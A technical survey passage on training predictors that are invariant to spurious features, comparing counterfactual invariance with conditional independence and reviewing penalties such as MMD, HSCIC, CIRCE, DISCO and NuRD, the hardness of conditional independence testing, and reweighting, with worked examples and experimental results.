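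That classifier is useless, but an accurate one can have the same flaw. Suppose the toy dataset has two core features, C₁ and C₂, which each agree with the label 80% of the time and are independent of each other and of S given the label. A classifier outputs C₁ when S = +1 and C₂ when S = −1. It is right 80% of the time for either label and either value of S, so it satisfies conditional independence exactly. No classifier that uses only C₁ and C₂ is more accurate, because when they disagree each is equally likely to be right. But flipping S changes the prediction whenever C₁ and C₂ differ, which is 32% of the time.

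### Individual predictions and distributions of predictions

Fawkes and Evans distinguish two kinds of invariance. Almost-sure invariance, which is Veitch and colleagues' definition, requires the prediction for each individual input to stay the same when Z changes. Distributional invariance requires that, among all cases with certain values of some variables W and with Z = z, the predictions have the same distribution as they would have had if Z had been z′. The XOR classifier satisfies distributional invariance because flipping Z changes as many predictions from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0.

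Almost-sure invariance implies distributional invariance whatever W contains. The converse holds only if W includes the prediction, because all examples in a group then have the same original prediction, so any change in prediction changes the group's distribution.

Fawkes and Evans proved that if W is a valid adjustment set, meaning that holding W fixed removes all non-causal association between Z and the prediction, then distributional invariance given W is equivalent to independence given W. In confounded anti-causal data, the label is such a set, so a conditional penalty of zero rules out a causal effect of Z on the distribution of predictions given the label. For example, if someone changed the genre of every five-star horror review, the distribution of predictions for those reviews would stay the same, even though many individual predictions might change.

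### One distribution, many causal models

When Z and the prediction are both binary, each input's prediction follows one of four patterns as Z changes: always 0, always 1, equal to Z, or the opposite of Z. A causal model assigns a share of the inputs to each pattern. All three models below produce the data in the XOR example, where predictions are split evenly between 0 and 1 for each value of Z.

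| Always 0 | Always 1 | Equal to Z | Opposite of Z | Predictions that flip with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last row is the XOR model, where U determines for each input whether the prediction copies Z or reverses it. A continuum of models lies between the first row and the last, and no amount of data on Z and the predictions can distinguish them. Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independences bounds the probability that a prediction stays the same when Z changes.

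Other facts can limit how many predictions flip. If a classifier outputs 1 for 95% of both groups, their formula implies that at most 10% of its predictions can flip. Accuracy also limits flips in anti-causal data, where changing Z does not change the label. If a binary classifier has error rate e for each label at both values of Z, at most 2e of its predictions can flip, because one of the two predictions must be wrong whenever they differ. For the classifier that switches between C₁ and C₂, this limit is 40%, and the actual rate is 32%.

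Only one of the models that fit the XOR data is fully invariant. More generally, Fawkes and Evans proved that among discrete causal models satisfying the required independences, the invariant ones have Lebesgue measure zero, so a model with parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being invariant. In the proof, the probability that the prediction stays the same when Z changes is a ratio of polynomials in the parameters. Since this ratio is below 1 for some parameter values, it can equal 1 only on a set of measure zero.

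Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group criterion, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, when the association is purely spurious and faithfulness holds. The causal graph determines which criterion applies. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data follows from the graph, rather than from effects that happen to cancel. The XOR example violates it because the inputs that copy Z exactly balance those that reverse it.

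A common defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has measure zero among all models with a given graph. Fawkes and Evans make a similar argument, but start from the models that already satisfy the independence. The common defence seems weak for a predictor trained with a penalty, because removing the dependence and cancelling it both lower the penalty. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, likewise compares choosing a predictor's coefficients to enforce independence to creating an unfaithful distribution.

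Silva also gives a continuous example. Suppose test scores are normally distributed in two groups, and a predictor rescales each score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The result has the same distribution in both groups, so it is independent of group membership. Now consider someone who scored two standard deviations above their group's mean. If that person had been in the other group, their rescaled score would have been 2ρ on average, where ρ is the correlation between the scores the same person would get in each group. If ρ is 1, the prediction is invariant, but if ρ is 0.5, this person's prediction would drop from 2 to an average of 1. Nobody observes both scores for one person, so we can't determine ρ from data, even from an experiment that assigns people to groups at random.

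Silva was replying to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022), which argues that any predictor satisfying demographic parity needs only a trivial modification to be counterfactually fair. The proof defines a latent variable equal to the prediction and builds a causal model in which the protected attribute doesn't affect that variable. In the XOR example, this amounts to treating Z XOR U as a third coin that Z doesn't affect. The data fit this model perfectly, but flipping the real Z would still change the outcome. Rosenblatt and Witter explicitly consider a setting where the analyst may choose the causal model. Silva objects that defining a variable mathematically doesn't make it a real cause, which seems right.

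### When Z affects the whole input

Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all discrete causal models, the only counterfactually invariant predictors are functions of variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every part of the input, only constant predictors are invariant. This is a serious problem for fairness, since many researchers have argued that nearly every recorded fact about a person depends on attributes such as race or sex.

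The exceptions have measure zero, but some are easy to construct. If Z adds either 0 or 2 to a whole number and the predictor uses only whether the total is odd or even, the prediction doesn't depend on Z even though the total does. The artificial test of BERT was also an exception, because a classifier that ignored the added suffixes would have been invariant even though Z affected the words. A result about "almost all" cases is therefore weak evidence about a case in which someone knows how Z acts on the input.

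The proof also covers only discrete variables. In Silva's example with ρ = 1, the rescaled score is invariant without being constant, even though both of its inputs, the raw score and the group, change with group membership. Fawkes and Evans don't establish how common such exceptions are among continuous models.

### What independence guarantees without invariance

Veitch and colleagues described their signature as in some sense the closest proxy for counterfactual invariance that observational data allow, but never claimed that it was sufficient. Enforcing the signature made BERT less sensitive to Z. Even without that effect, independence would be useful because it is enough to keep the average loss stable in anti-causal data.

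Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give a short proof. Suppose that P(Y) and P(X | Y, Z) stay fixed while P(Z | Y) changes in any way. Let R(y, z) be the average loss on examples with label y and spurious feature z. Then

expected loss = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P(z | y) R(y, z)

For a given predictor, R(y, z) depends only on P(X | Y, Z), so it doesn't change. The loss on an example depends only on its prediction and its label, so if f(X) is independent of Z given Y, the loss is too, and R(y, z) has the same value R(y) for every z. Since the probabilities P(z | y) add up to 1 for each label, the expected loss is Σ_y P(y) R(y), which doesn't depend on P(Z | Y).

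The argument doesn't rely on counterfactual invariance. The classifier that switches between C₁ and C₂ is 80% accurate whether S agrees with the label 90% or 10% of the time. The argument assumes overlap, meaning that every combination of label and Z that occurs in deployment also occurs in training. Otherwise, the training data don't constrain R(y, z) for the new combinations.

A predictor whose loss is constant across these shifts may still have a high loss, so Makar and D'Amour also showed that the best such predictor satisfies conditional independence. Their result assumes that the label affects the input only through features that Z doesn't influence and that a model can recover from the input. They consider this assumption plausible for pneumonia and sex in chest X-rays, but not for heart conditions and age in electrocardiograms, where the same condition looks very different in a child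 and an adult.

They tested the X-ray case on CheXpert, a public dataset. In training, women made up 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of the healthy ones. In the test sets, the women's share of pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95%, with the men's share of healthy patients set to match. An ordinary network did best on the training mix but deteriorated quickly as the mix changed. A second network was trained with an MMD penalty, computed after reweighting the examples so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated. It did worse than the ordinary network on the training mix but better on the mixes that differed most from it. Penalising dependence separately within each label was less stable. Each training batch had only 64 images, with about two men with pneumonia on average.

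### Penalties that are small but not zero

In practice, a penalty never reaches exactly zero, so we need to know how much the loss can change when the penalty is merely small. With a binary Z, let Δ(y) be the change in P(Z = 1 | y) from training to deployment. The formula for expected loss gives

change in expected loss = Σ_y P(y) Δ(y) [R(y, 1) − R(y, 0)]

For a fixed label, the loss is a function of the prediction, and the bracket is the difference between its averages in the two groups. A kernel comes with a space of functions, each with a norm that measures roughly how large and how rough it is. MMD is the largest difference in averages for any function with a norm of at most 1, as *Kernel Tests of Equivalence (2026)* defines it. Dividing the loss by its norm gives such a function, so

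|R(y, 1) − R(y, 0)| ≤ (norm of the loss) × (MMD between the groups with label y)

Each Δ(y) is at most 1 in size, so the change in expected loss is at most the largest norm times the largest MMD. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) state a similar bound for a penalty on the representation in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. If the MMD is at most τ in data where Y and Z are unrelated, the loss after a shift exceeds the loss in that data by less than 2τ. Their bound has no norm because they assume that a function built from the loss belongs to the class over which MMD takes its maximum.

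Squared error on predicted probabilities has a norm of about 1.13 under the Laplacian kernel exp(−|a − b|). If the MMD is 0.05 for each label, shifting the toy dataset from 90% to 10% agreement can change the squared error by at most 0.8 × 1.13 × 0.05, or about 0.045.

For other combinations of loss and kernel, the norm is infinite. Functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are analytic, so their values near any one point determine them everywhere (Karvonen and Oates, 2026, *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*). The 0-1 loss, which counts errors, is constant on each side of the decision threshold and jumps at it. An analytic function that is constant on one side would have to be constant everywhere, so the 0-1 loss isn't in the space. Squared error isn't either, because the space contains no polynomials except zero. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems*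 (2021) extends this known result to many other kernels. Cross-entropy isn't in the space because it is unbounded, and every function in the space is bounded. Functions in the space can approximate a smooth loss, but their norms may grow quickly as the approximation improves.

Because the 0-1 loss jumps when a predicted probability crosses 50%, even a slight dependence on S can greatly reduce accuracy after a shift. Suppose a classifier gives the label suggested by C₁ and C₂ a probability of 94% when they agree. When they disagree, it gives +1 a probability of 51% if S = +1 and 49% if S = −1. Within each label, the MMD between the predictions for the two values of S is only 0.0064 with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. But S determines the predicted label whenever C₁ and C₂ disagree, so accuracy falls from 92.8% in training to 67.2% after the shift, while cross-entropy rises by only about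 0.01.

A user who has recorded Z can check for this without a kernel by measuring held-out accuracy for each combination of label and Z. In this example, accuracy is 96% where S agrees with the label and 64% where it doesn't.

### Stable accuracy and equal treatment

Suppose a hospital wants a pneumonia detector to keep its average accuracy as the mix of patients changes. If its data are anti-causal and only the association between sex and disease shifts, the hospital needs conditional independence. It doesn't need to know what any patient's X-ray would have looked like if the patient had been of the other sex.

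Counterfactual invariance concerns whether a rejected job applicant would still have been rejected had they been of another race. Equal rejection rates across races don't answer that question, and US courts have sometimes distinguished between the two criteria. Anthis and Veitch cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in outcomes was not enough to prove discrimination. Independence tests can still rule out invariance when there is no confounding. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data (2025)* shows that counterfactual fairness then implies demographic parity, so a violation of parity refutes counterfactual fairness.

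Passing such a test proves much less. To establish equal treatment, someone has to decide what the counterfactual is. Anthis and Veitch ask whether a Black defendant, had he been White, would have grown up in the same neighbourhood and had the same schooling and job. Once that is decided, a developer can restrict the predictor to facts that race doesn't affect, if there are any, or compare its outputs on both versions of the person's file.

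## Conditioning on the label when the spurious feature is continuous

The conditional penalties described so far compare examples that share a label. If the label is continuous, such as a camera angle, a batch may contain no two examples with the same label, so the penalties have nothing to compare. It is less of a problem if only the spurious feature Z is continuous, because HSIC handles continuous variables and can be computed separately within each label.

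Sorting continuous labels into bins helps only partly. Suppose Y is uniform within a bin of width w, Z is Y plus noise, and a predictor returns Y exactly. The predictor is independent of Z given Y, but its covariance with Z within the bin is w²/12, because examples with higher labels have both higher predictions and higher values of Z. Halving the width removes three quarters of this false dependence but halves the number of examples in each bin.

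The usual alternative is to regress Z, and often the prediction too, on the label and penalise only the dependence that remains. How well the penalty works then depends on the quality of the regression.

### HSCIC: comparing each example with its neighbours

In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) start from a causal graph, which the user searches for a valid adjustment set S for the effect of Z on the outcome. They prove that if the prediction is independent of Z given S, it is counterfactually invariant to Z in every causal model with that graph. In confounded anti-causal data, S can be the label. If age affects both Z and the outcome, S might be age instead. The theorem also covers invariance within subgroups that share the observed values of some variables W, provided that S is a valid adjustment set for Z and W together and the prediction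 is independent of both given S.

This sufficient condition is consistent with the XOR example because Quinzan and colleagues require only distributional invariance. They consider counterfactuals about single individuals too fine-grained for their setting.

Their penalty is the Hilbert-Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion, HSCIC. To compute it at a value s of the conditioning variable, kernel ridge regression first gives each example i in the batch a weight wᵢ(s), which is typically largest for examples whose own value is close to s. Let aᵢ be the kernel feature vector of the prediction for example i, and bᵢ the kernel feature vector of its Z. Then

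HSCIC(s) = ‖ Σᵢ wᵢ(s) aᵢ⊗bᵢ − (Σᵢ wᵢ(s) aᵢ) ⊗ (Σᵢ wᵢ(s) bᵢ) ‖

where a⊗b contains every product of a coordinate of a with a coordinate of b. The first term estimates the joint distribution of prediction and Z near s, and the second estimates what that distribution would be under independence. With equal weights, the squared value would be the ordinary HSIC of the batch. Averaging over the values of s in the batch gives the penalty.

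The formula uses three regressions on the conditioning variable, one each for the prediction, Z and the two together. Only the regression for Z can be fitted before training. The other two involve predictions, which change with every update, so they have to be re-estimated on each batch, from perhaps a few hundred examples.

### CIRCE: one regression before training

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid the repeated regressions with a penalty called CIRCE, short for Conditional Independence Regression CovariancE. It relies on a result that Daudin published in 1980. The representation φ(X) is independent of Z given Y exactly when

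E[ g(φ(X)) × ( h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y] ) ] = 0

for all square-integrable functions g and h. The bracket is the residual of h after regression on the label. Its average is zero at every value of Y, so its covariance with any function of Y is zero too. Whatever φ(X) reveals about the label therefore drops out of the expression by itself, and there is no need to regress φ(X) on Y.

Before training, the user sets aside M examples and fits a kernel ridge regression from Y to the kernel features of Z. This step needs no images or text, only the recorded values of Y and Z. Leave-one-out error determines the bandwidth for Y and the strength of the ridge term, which shrinks the regression to limit overfitting. For each training batch of B examples, the program subtracts the regression's predictions from the features of Z and computes the matrix Kᶜ of inner products between the residuals. The penalty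 is

CIRCE ≈ tr( K_φ (K_Y ∘ Kᶜ) ) / (B(B − 1))

where K_φ and K_Y contain the kernel similarities of the representations and the labels, and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Because of K_Y, pairs with similar labels count most, so positive dependence at some labels can't simply cancel negative dependence at others. With Gaussian kernels, the population value is zero exactly when conditional independence holds.

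No regression has to be fitted within the batch, whereas HSCIC needs two. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√B plus, in favourable conditions, about 1/M^(1/4), where B is the batch size and M is the number of held-out examples. The second term comes from the regression, and halving it takes 16 times as many held-out examples. This is slow, but M can be much larger than B.

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and with a penalty based on the generalised covariance measure (GCM) from Shah and Peters (2018), *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. GCM regresses both the representation and Z on the conditioning variable, then divides the covariance of the two residuals by the estimated standard deviation of that covariance. It needs one new regression per batch. Because it uses the residual of Z itself, not of functions of Z, it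 misses some kinds of dependence.

Pogodin and colleagues ran synthetic tests with 10,000 examples per dataset, 8,000 of them for training. A variable S affected Z, the other inputs and the target, so the penalties conditioned on S instead of the target. Because they knew the equations, they could set Z to other values and measure the variance of each example's predictions. The table gives the average of this variance next to the squared error.

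| Penalty | Error, dataset 1 | Variation with Z | Error, dataset 2 | Variation with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.258 |
| GCM | 0.198 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.169 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| HSCIC | 0.197 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.168 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| CIRCE | 0.197 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.168 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

All three penalties nearly eliminated the variation, and they reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. Much of that loss was unavoidable, because in both datasets the target is roughly five times Z, and a third of the variance of Z is noise that S doesn't determine and an invariant predictor can't use. Since this share is the same in both datasets, the difference between errors of 0.2 and 1.2 may reflect scaling, so it is safer to compare errors only within a dataset.

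The penalties differed more when one variable had 2, 5, 10 or 20 dimensions. When Z was high-dimensional, CIRCE and HSCIC had similar trade-offs between error and variation, while GCM lost more accuracy for the same invariance. When S was high-dimensional, the regression became harder. HSCIC got worse as dimensions were added and failed completely at 20, and GCM again lost more accuracy than CIRCE.

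Pogodin and colleagues also tested on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes. They used a label Y to set each shape's vertical position, then moved the shape up or down at random. The network had to predict Y. Horizontal position was a more precise guide to Y than vertical position in the training data, but was unrelated to Y in the test data. When horizontal position was Y plus noise, GCM did well, and CIRCE matched it at high penalty weights and beat HSCIC.

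They then set the horizontal position to Y + αZ², where Z was symmetric noise, and recorded Z instead of the position. Given Y, the position depends on Z but has zero covariance with it, because positive and negative values of Z have the same effect. GCM therefore doesn't penalise a network for using the horizontal position. CIRCE uses kernel features of Z, which can represent functions such as Z². CIRCE did best here, followed by HSCIC, with GCM well behind. On photographs of faces, where the task was to estimate camera pose without relying on the direction of the light, CIRCE did only slightly better than HSCIC, and GCM was numerically unstable.

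### Distance correlation and a broader causal claim

CIRCE and HSCIC require choosing several kernels and bandwidths. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) instead uses conditional distance correlation, which works with plain distances between predictions and between values of Z. At each label value, examples with nearby labels get larger weights. The method subtracts weighted row and column averages from the two distance matrices, multiplies the results entry by entry and takes a weighted sum. Dividing by the corresponding quantities for each variable alone gives a number from 0 to 1. If the average distances are finite, the population value is zero only if the predictions and Z are independent given the label.

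The user still chooses λ and a bandwidth for the label. A direct calculation needs memory proportional to the cube of the batch size. The variant DISCOₘ reduces this by computing the correlation at a random 20% of the batch's labels. Another, sDISCO, also reduces it, to the square of the batch size, by rearranging the sums, and can still use every label.

Kavak and colleagues also analyze a causal model in which the label causes the input. A spurious feature in this model can be a confounder, a product of selection, or a mediator through which the label influences the input. They prove that if predictions are independent of all these features given the label, the predictor is "causally stable", meaning that the label affects the distribution of predictions only through the intended path from label to input, and that no non-causal association between label and prediction remains. The same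 penalty therefore suits all three kinds of feature, which agrees with what Kaur and colleagues found for anti-causal data.

Causal stability is weaker than it may sound, because the theorem concerns the probabilities of predictions, not how the prediction for each input would change if S changed. A constant predictor is causally stable, as Kavak and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier that switches between C₁ and C₂ is too, although changing S flips 32% of its predictions.

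One experiment did measure the effect of changes to individual pictures. Networks learned to tell large dSprites shapes from small ones when both position coordinates were spurious, and moving the shapes then produced true counterfactual pictures. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to position. Penalizing both coordinates nearly eliminated this sensitivity. Penalizing only the horizontal coordinate reduced sensitivity to both, but some remained.

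The larger comparison covered six datasets, three of which had continuous spurious features. In the dSprites task, horizontal position was again spurious. The blob images contained two bright spots, only one of which was a valid basis for predicting the label. In the face photographs, the network had to classify poses into three categories despite changes in the direction and height of the light.

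| Training | dSprites (R²) | Blobs (R²) | Faces (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.417 | 0.281 | 60.7% |
| HSCIC | 0.568 | 0.470 | 70.8% |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 0.748 | 68.1% |
| sDISCO | 0.687 | 0.751 | 77.0% |
| DISCOₘ | 0.688 | 0.759 | 80.4% |
| No penalty, unbiased training data | 0.757 | 0.889 | 97.6% |

R² is the share of the variance in the label that the predictions explain. DISCOₘ scored highest on all three datasets, though only barely on the blobs. On the faces, it was still 17 points below a network trained on unbiased data. The ranking of the methods was less consistent on the datasets with categorical features. CIRCE was best on Waterbirds, with 89.4% balanced accuracy against 87.4% for sDISCO. On MNLI, CIRCE's worst-group accuracy was 51.6%, lower than the 61.6% of ordinary training, while sDISCO reached 76.0%.

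These numbers probably overstate the performance of all the methods somewhat, because Kavak and colleagues chose models using unbiased validation data on every dataset except MNLI. Implementation mattered as much as the choice of method. Correcting an error in an earlier version of sDISCO raised R² on dSprites from 0.619 to 0.687 and accuracy on the faces from 69.4% to 77.0%, but lowered R² on the blobs from 0.788 to 0.751.

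### What no test can guarantee

Training with any of these penalties doesn't guarantee that the learned representation is conditionally independent of Z. A statistical test of conditional independence is valid if it reports dependence no more often than a chosen rate, say 5%, when there is none. Its power is how often it reports dependence that exists. Shah and Peters proved that if a test is valid for every continuous distribution, its power against any continuous alternative is no higher than its false-positive rate, so it detects dependence no better than a test that reports dependence at random 5% of the time.

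Ordinary independence has no such limit, and neither does conditional independence when the label has only a few values, since one can shuffle Z among examples with the same label and check whether the original dependence was unusual compared with the shuffled data. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong when the conditioning variable C is continuous, using an example in which two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent noise. The two are independent given C, but anyone who doesn't know to look at that digit will see them as strongly dependent and C as irrelevant. For any conditionally dependent case, there is a conditionally independent case of this kind that the test can't distinguish from it.

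Real data rarely carry information in the thirtieth decimal place, so He and colleagues looked for the reasons conditional independence tests fail in ordinary cases. They studied the kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI), which regresses kernel features of both variables on the conditioning variable and measures the dependence between the residuals. They show that a valid test with power would be easy to construct if the true regressions were known, so the difficulty lies entirely in estimating them.

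Shrinkage in the regressions on Y can leave the residuals correlated even when the representation and Z are independent given Y. For example, let Y have a standard normal distribution, and let Z = Y + N₁ and M = Y + N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are independent normal noise with variance 1. The input contains Z and M, and the representation is M. Given Y, M and Z are independent, and each has a true slope of 1 on Y. Ridge regression shrinks slopes towards zero, so suppose it estimates 0.8 for both. The residuals are then N₁ + 0.2Y and N₂ + 0.2Y, and their covariance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 instead of zero.

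With 200 test examples, a 5% test based on this covariance would report dependence about 8% of the time. With 10,000 it would do so 97% of the time, because more test data make the test more sensitive to the same error in the slopes. He et al. prove more generally that if KCI's regression error stays fixed as the test sample grows, the test eventually rejects almost always, even when the regression and the test use separate data. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) also traces the false positives of kernel tests to the slow convergence of the regressions.

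In simulations by He and colleagues with a multi-dimensional conditioning variable, the test's false positive rate reached 21% when the same coordinates determined both the averages of the two variables and the dependence between them. The rate fell to 10% when some coordinates determined the averages and others determined the dependence, but the test then missed 8% of real dependences.

The test can also miss dependence when the regressions are accurate. He et al. constructed two variables whose residuals have a correlation of sin(C), which is positive for some values of C and negative for others. The correlation averages to zero, so GCM doesn't detect the dependence. KCI can detect it if the kernel on C is narrow enough to separate the positive regions from the negative ones, but wide enough that more than a few pairs of examples contribute. The best bandwidth for this may be quite different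 from the best one for the regressions. Choosing the bandwidth with the highest apparent power helps to find real dependence, but when the regressions had only 200 examples, it also tended to favor bandwidths that picked up their errors.

### Regression error in a penalty

A penalty is used only to rank representations, whereas a test is used to decide whether dependence is present. Regression error would therefore not affect training if it added the same amount to the penalty for every representation. In the linear example, though, the amount depends on how much information the representation contains about the label.

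CIRCE uses M as it is and takes the residual only for Z. The covariance between M and Z − 0.8Y is 0.2, five times as large as when using residuals for both variables. A test based on it would be wrong about half the time with 200 examples. This may partly explain why He and colleagues call CIRCE useful as a penalty but generally a much worse test than KCI. CIRCE compensates by fitting its one regression to many more examples than a batch contains, and the false covariance disappears if that regression is exact.

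If the regression of Z on the label isn't exact, training can lower the penalty in the example either by shrinking M, which discards information about the label, or by mixing in some of the spurious feature. The combination M − Z/6 has zero covariance with Z − 0.8Y, so its penalty is zero even though it falls as Z rises for any fixed label. M alone doesn't depend on Z once the label is fixed, yet its penalty is positive. Because CIRCE fits its regression only once, the error is the same in every batch, and training can settle on such a combination. With GCM and the same 20% shrinkage, the error still favours some use of Z, but the coefficient is about −0.04 instead of −0.17.

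Because of the hardness theorem, a low penalty value is evidence of conditional independence only if the relevant distributions change smoothly enough with the label for the regression to estimate them. The penalties can still be useful, and they clearly improved predictions in the experiments.

### Reweighting first

Another approach is to weight the training examples to remove the association between Y and Z. An example with label y and spurious feature z gets the weight P(y)/P(y | z), so unusual combinations count more. In the toy dataset, where S agrees with the label 90% of the time, examples where they agree get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the others get 0.5/0.1 = 5. After weighting, S is independent of the label, so a perfect predictor outputs +1 equally often for both values of S. Marginal independence therefore no longer limits accuracy to 60%.

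Makar and colleagues combine such weights with an MMD penalty on the representation. Their method needs Z only during training. They also report that models trained with the penalty can learn from fewer examples than models trained with standard regularisation, even when the data contain no shortcut.

A predictor can satisfy marginal independence in the weighted data and still depend on Z among examples with the same label. For example, a predictor that returned the right label when S = +1 and the wrong one when S = −1 would output +1 half the time for both values of S. The penalty would allow this extreme case, though the prediction loss would rule it out.

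Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, close this gap with Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), where "nuisance" means the spurious feature. After weighting the data, they penalise dependence between Z and the pair formed by the label and the representation. If the pair is independent of Z, the representation is also independent of Z given the label. The weights depend only on Y and Z, so this conditional independence holds in the original data too. NuRD can thus enforce the same condition as CIRCE without regressing kernel features on the label.

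Puli and colleagues measure the dependence by training a second network, a critic, and using its classifications to estimate the mutual information, which is zero only under independence. The critic can take a whole image region as Z. This is an advantage over methods that group images by the value of Z, since each group would then contain a single image, and over CIRCE, which Pogodin and colleagues designed for a Z of fairly low dimension.

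Their chest X-ray experiment uses this. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one collection, MIMIC, and 90% of the healthy ones from another, CheXpert. The test data reversed these proportions. Scanners leave traces across the whole image, so cropping can't remove them, and nobody had recorded all the relevant differences. Puli and colleagues used the four-pixel border of each 32 × 32 image as Z, because it shows the scanner's traces but not the lungs.

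| Training | Accuracy on training mix | Accuracy on reversed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 37% |
| NuRD with weights | 75% | 61% |
| NuRD with generated images | 70% | 41% |

Half of the test images showed pneumonia, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. NuRD with weights beat guessing, while ordinary training did worse. Still, 61% accuracy is far too low for a usable detector, and it isn't known how well a model free of all scanner effects would have done. The last row is for a variant that replaces the weights with a generative model, which creates images for every combination of label and border. On Waterbirds, with the edges of the picture as Z, NuRD with weights reached 83% on reversed backgrounds, compared with 66% for ordinary training and 90% for a network trained on balanced data.

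### Using the spurious feature to read the rest of the input

Puli and colleagues object that counterfactual invariance is too strict because it rejects every predictor that varies with Z, even if Z only helps to interpret other features. Suppose two diagnoses are equally common, and a clean scanner's reading matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, while a noisy scanner's reading matches 60% of the time. A sensible model would follow the reading from either scanner but be more confident about the clean scans. A predictor that satisfies conditional independence can't do this, because its predictions must have the same distribution for both scanners given the diagnosis. It can therefore be no more accurate on the clean scans than on the noisy ones, which limits its accuracy to 60%.

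Their theory requires a weaker condition, that Z adds no information about the label in the weighted data once the representation is known. A representation made up of the reading and the type of scanner meets this condition. They prove that the best predictor built on such a representation never does worse, in expected log-likelihood, than one that ignores the input, however the association between Y and Z changes. In the example, this predictor's cross-entropy loss is 0.20 on clean scans and 0.67 on noisy ones, both below the 0.69 from always predicting 50%.

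Kavak and colleagues reply that a predictor built on such a representation depends on the nuisance and so isn't stable when the nuisance shifts. This is true in the example, because the average loss rises if more patients go through the noisy scanner. But the stable alternative has a loss of at least 0.67 on both scanners, so it is stable only because it does equally badly on both. That would be hard to justify in a hospital that cares about correct diagnoses. The case for strict independence is better when Z is a protected attribute and equal error rates matter in themselves.

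The penalty that Puli and colleagues use in practice lacks the advantage they argue for. They found that training with the weaker condition alone can get stuck at representations that contain only the nuisance, so they also require the representation to be independent of Z in the weighted data. This requirement excludes a representation that includes the scanner type.

### When some combinations are rare

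Weighting requires every combination of Y and Z to occur, and it becomes unreliable well before any combination disappears. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give equally precise averages. The table gives the effective sample size for a balanced label and a binary S, like those in the toy dataset.

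| S agrees with label | Weight of a counterexample | Effective share of the data | Batches of 64 with no counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 50 | 4% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 500 | 0.4% | 94% |

At 99% agreement, more than half the batches contain no examples where S and the label disagree, and in most of the others one or two examples dominate the loss and the penalty. If S always agrees with the label, no weighting can separate them. Kavak and colleagues point out that this limit applies to every method that relies on observed data alone, including theirs.

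The weights can also be wrong. When Z is an image region, a network has to estimate P(y | z), and if it memorises its training data, it will give every observed label a probability near 1. With a balanced label, all the weights are then about 0.5, and the weighting changes nothing. Puli and colleagues therefore estimate each example's weight with a network trained on other examples.

With a continuous label, the weight becomes a ratio of probability densities, and rare combinations can be a problem even at moderate correlations. If Y and Z are jointly normal, every combination has a positive density, but the weights have infinite variance when the correlation is 0.5 or more. This is because the squared weights of extreme combinations, such as a very high Y with a very low Z, grow at least as fast as the density of those combinations shrinks. In the linear example, where Z is Y plus noise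 of equal variance, the correlation is 0.71.

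## Making a model's errors independent of its inputs

Greenfeld and Shalit's loss is the HSIC between the input X and the residual Y − f(X). It doesn't require a record of Z, and it can replace the prediction loss entirely. A constant predictor satisfies the penalties on dependence between predictions and Z, but this loss penalizes it because its residual is Y minus a constant, which depends on X exactly as Y does.

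### Origins in causal discovery

Researchers first used the idea to work out which of two variables causes the other. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2009) studied models with additive noise, Y = f*(X) + N, where N is independent of X. If X causes Y in this way, usually no function of Y predicts X with a residual independent of Y. One can therefore fit a model in each direction and choose the direction whose residuals are independent of the input. This fails, for example, when f* is linear and X and N are both normally distributed, because the residuals are then independent of the input in both directions.

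Hoyer and colleagues fitted the function with a method that assumes normal noise, then tested the residuals with HSIC. Mooij, Janzing and colleagues thought this inconsistent, since the approach benefits from non-normal noise. In *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference* (2009), they instead chose the function that minimises the HSIC itself. To compare methods, they drew 300 points from Y = X² + N and tested whether the residuals depended on X, with a small p-value being evidence of dependence.

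| Fitting method | p-value, normal noise | p-value, exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising HSIC | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Least squares | 0.66 | 0.0010 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.87 | 0.0028 |

With exponential noise, only the HSIC fit passed the test. The true noise in that sample had a p-value of 0.24, so the fitted residuals looked more independent of X than the true noise did, which suggests some overfitting.

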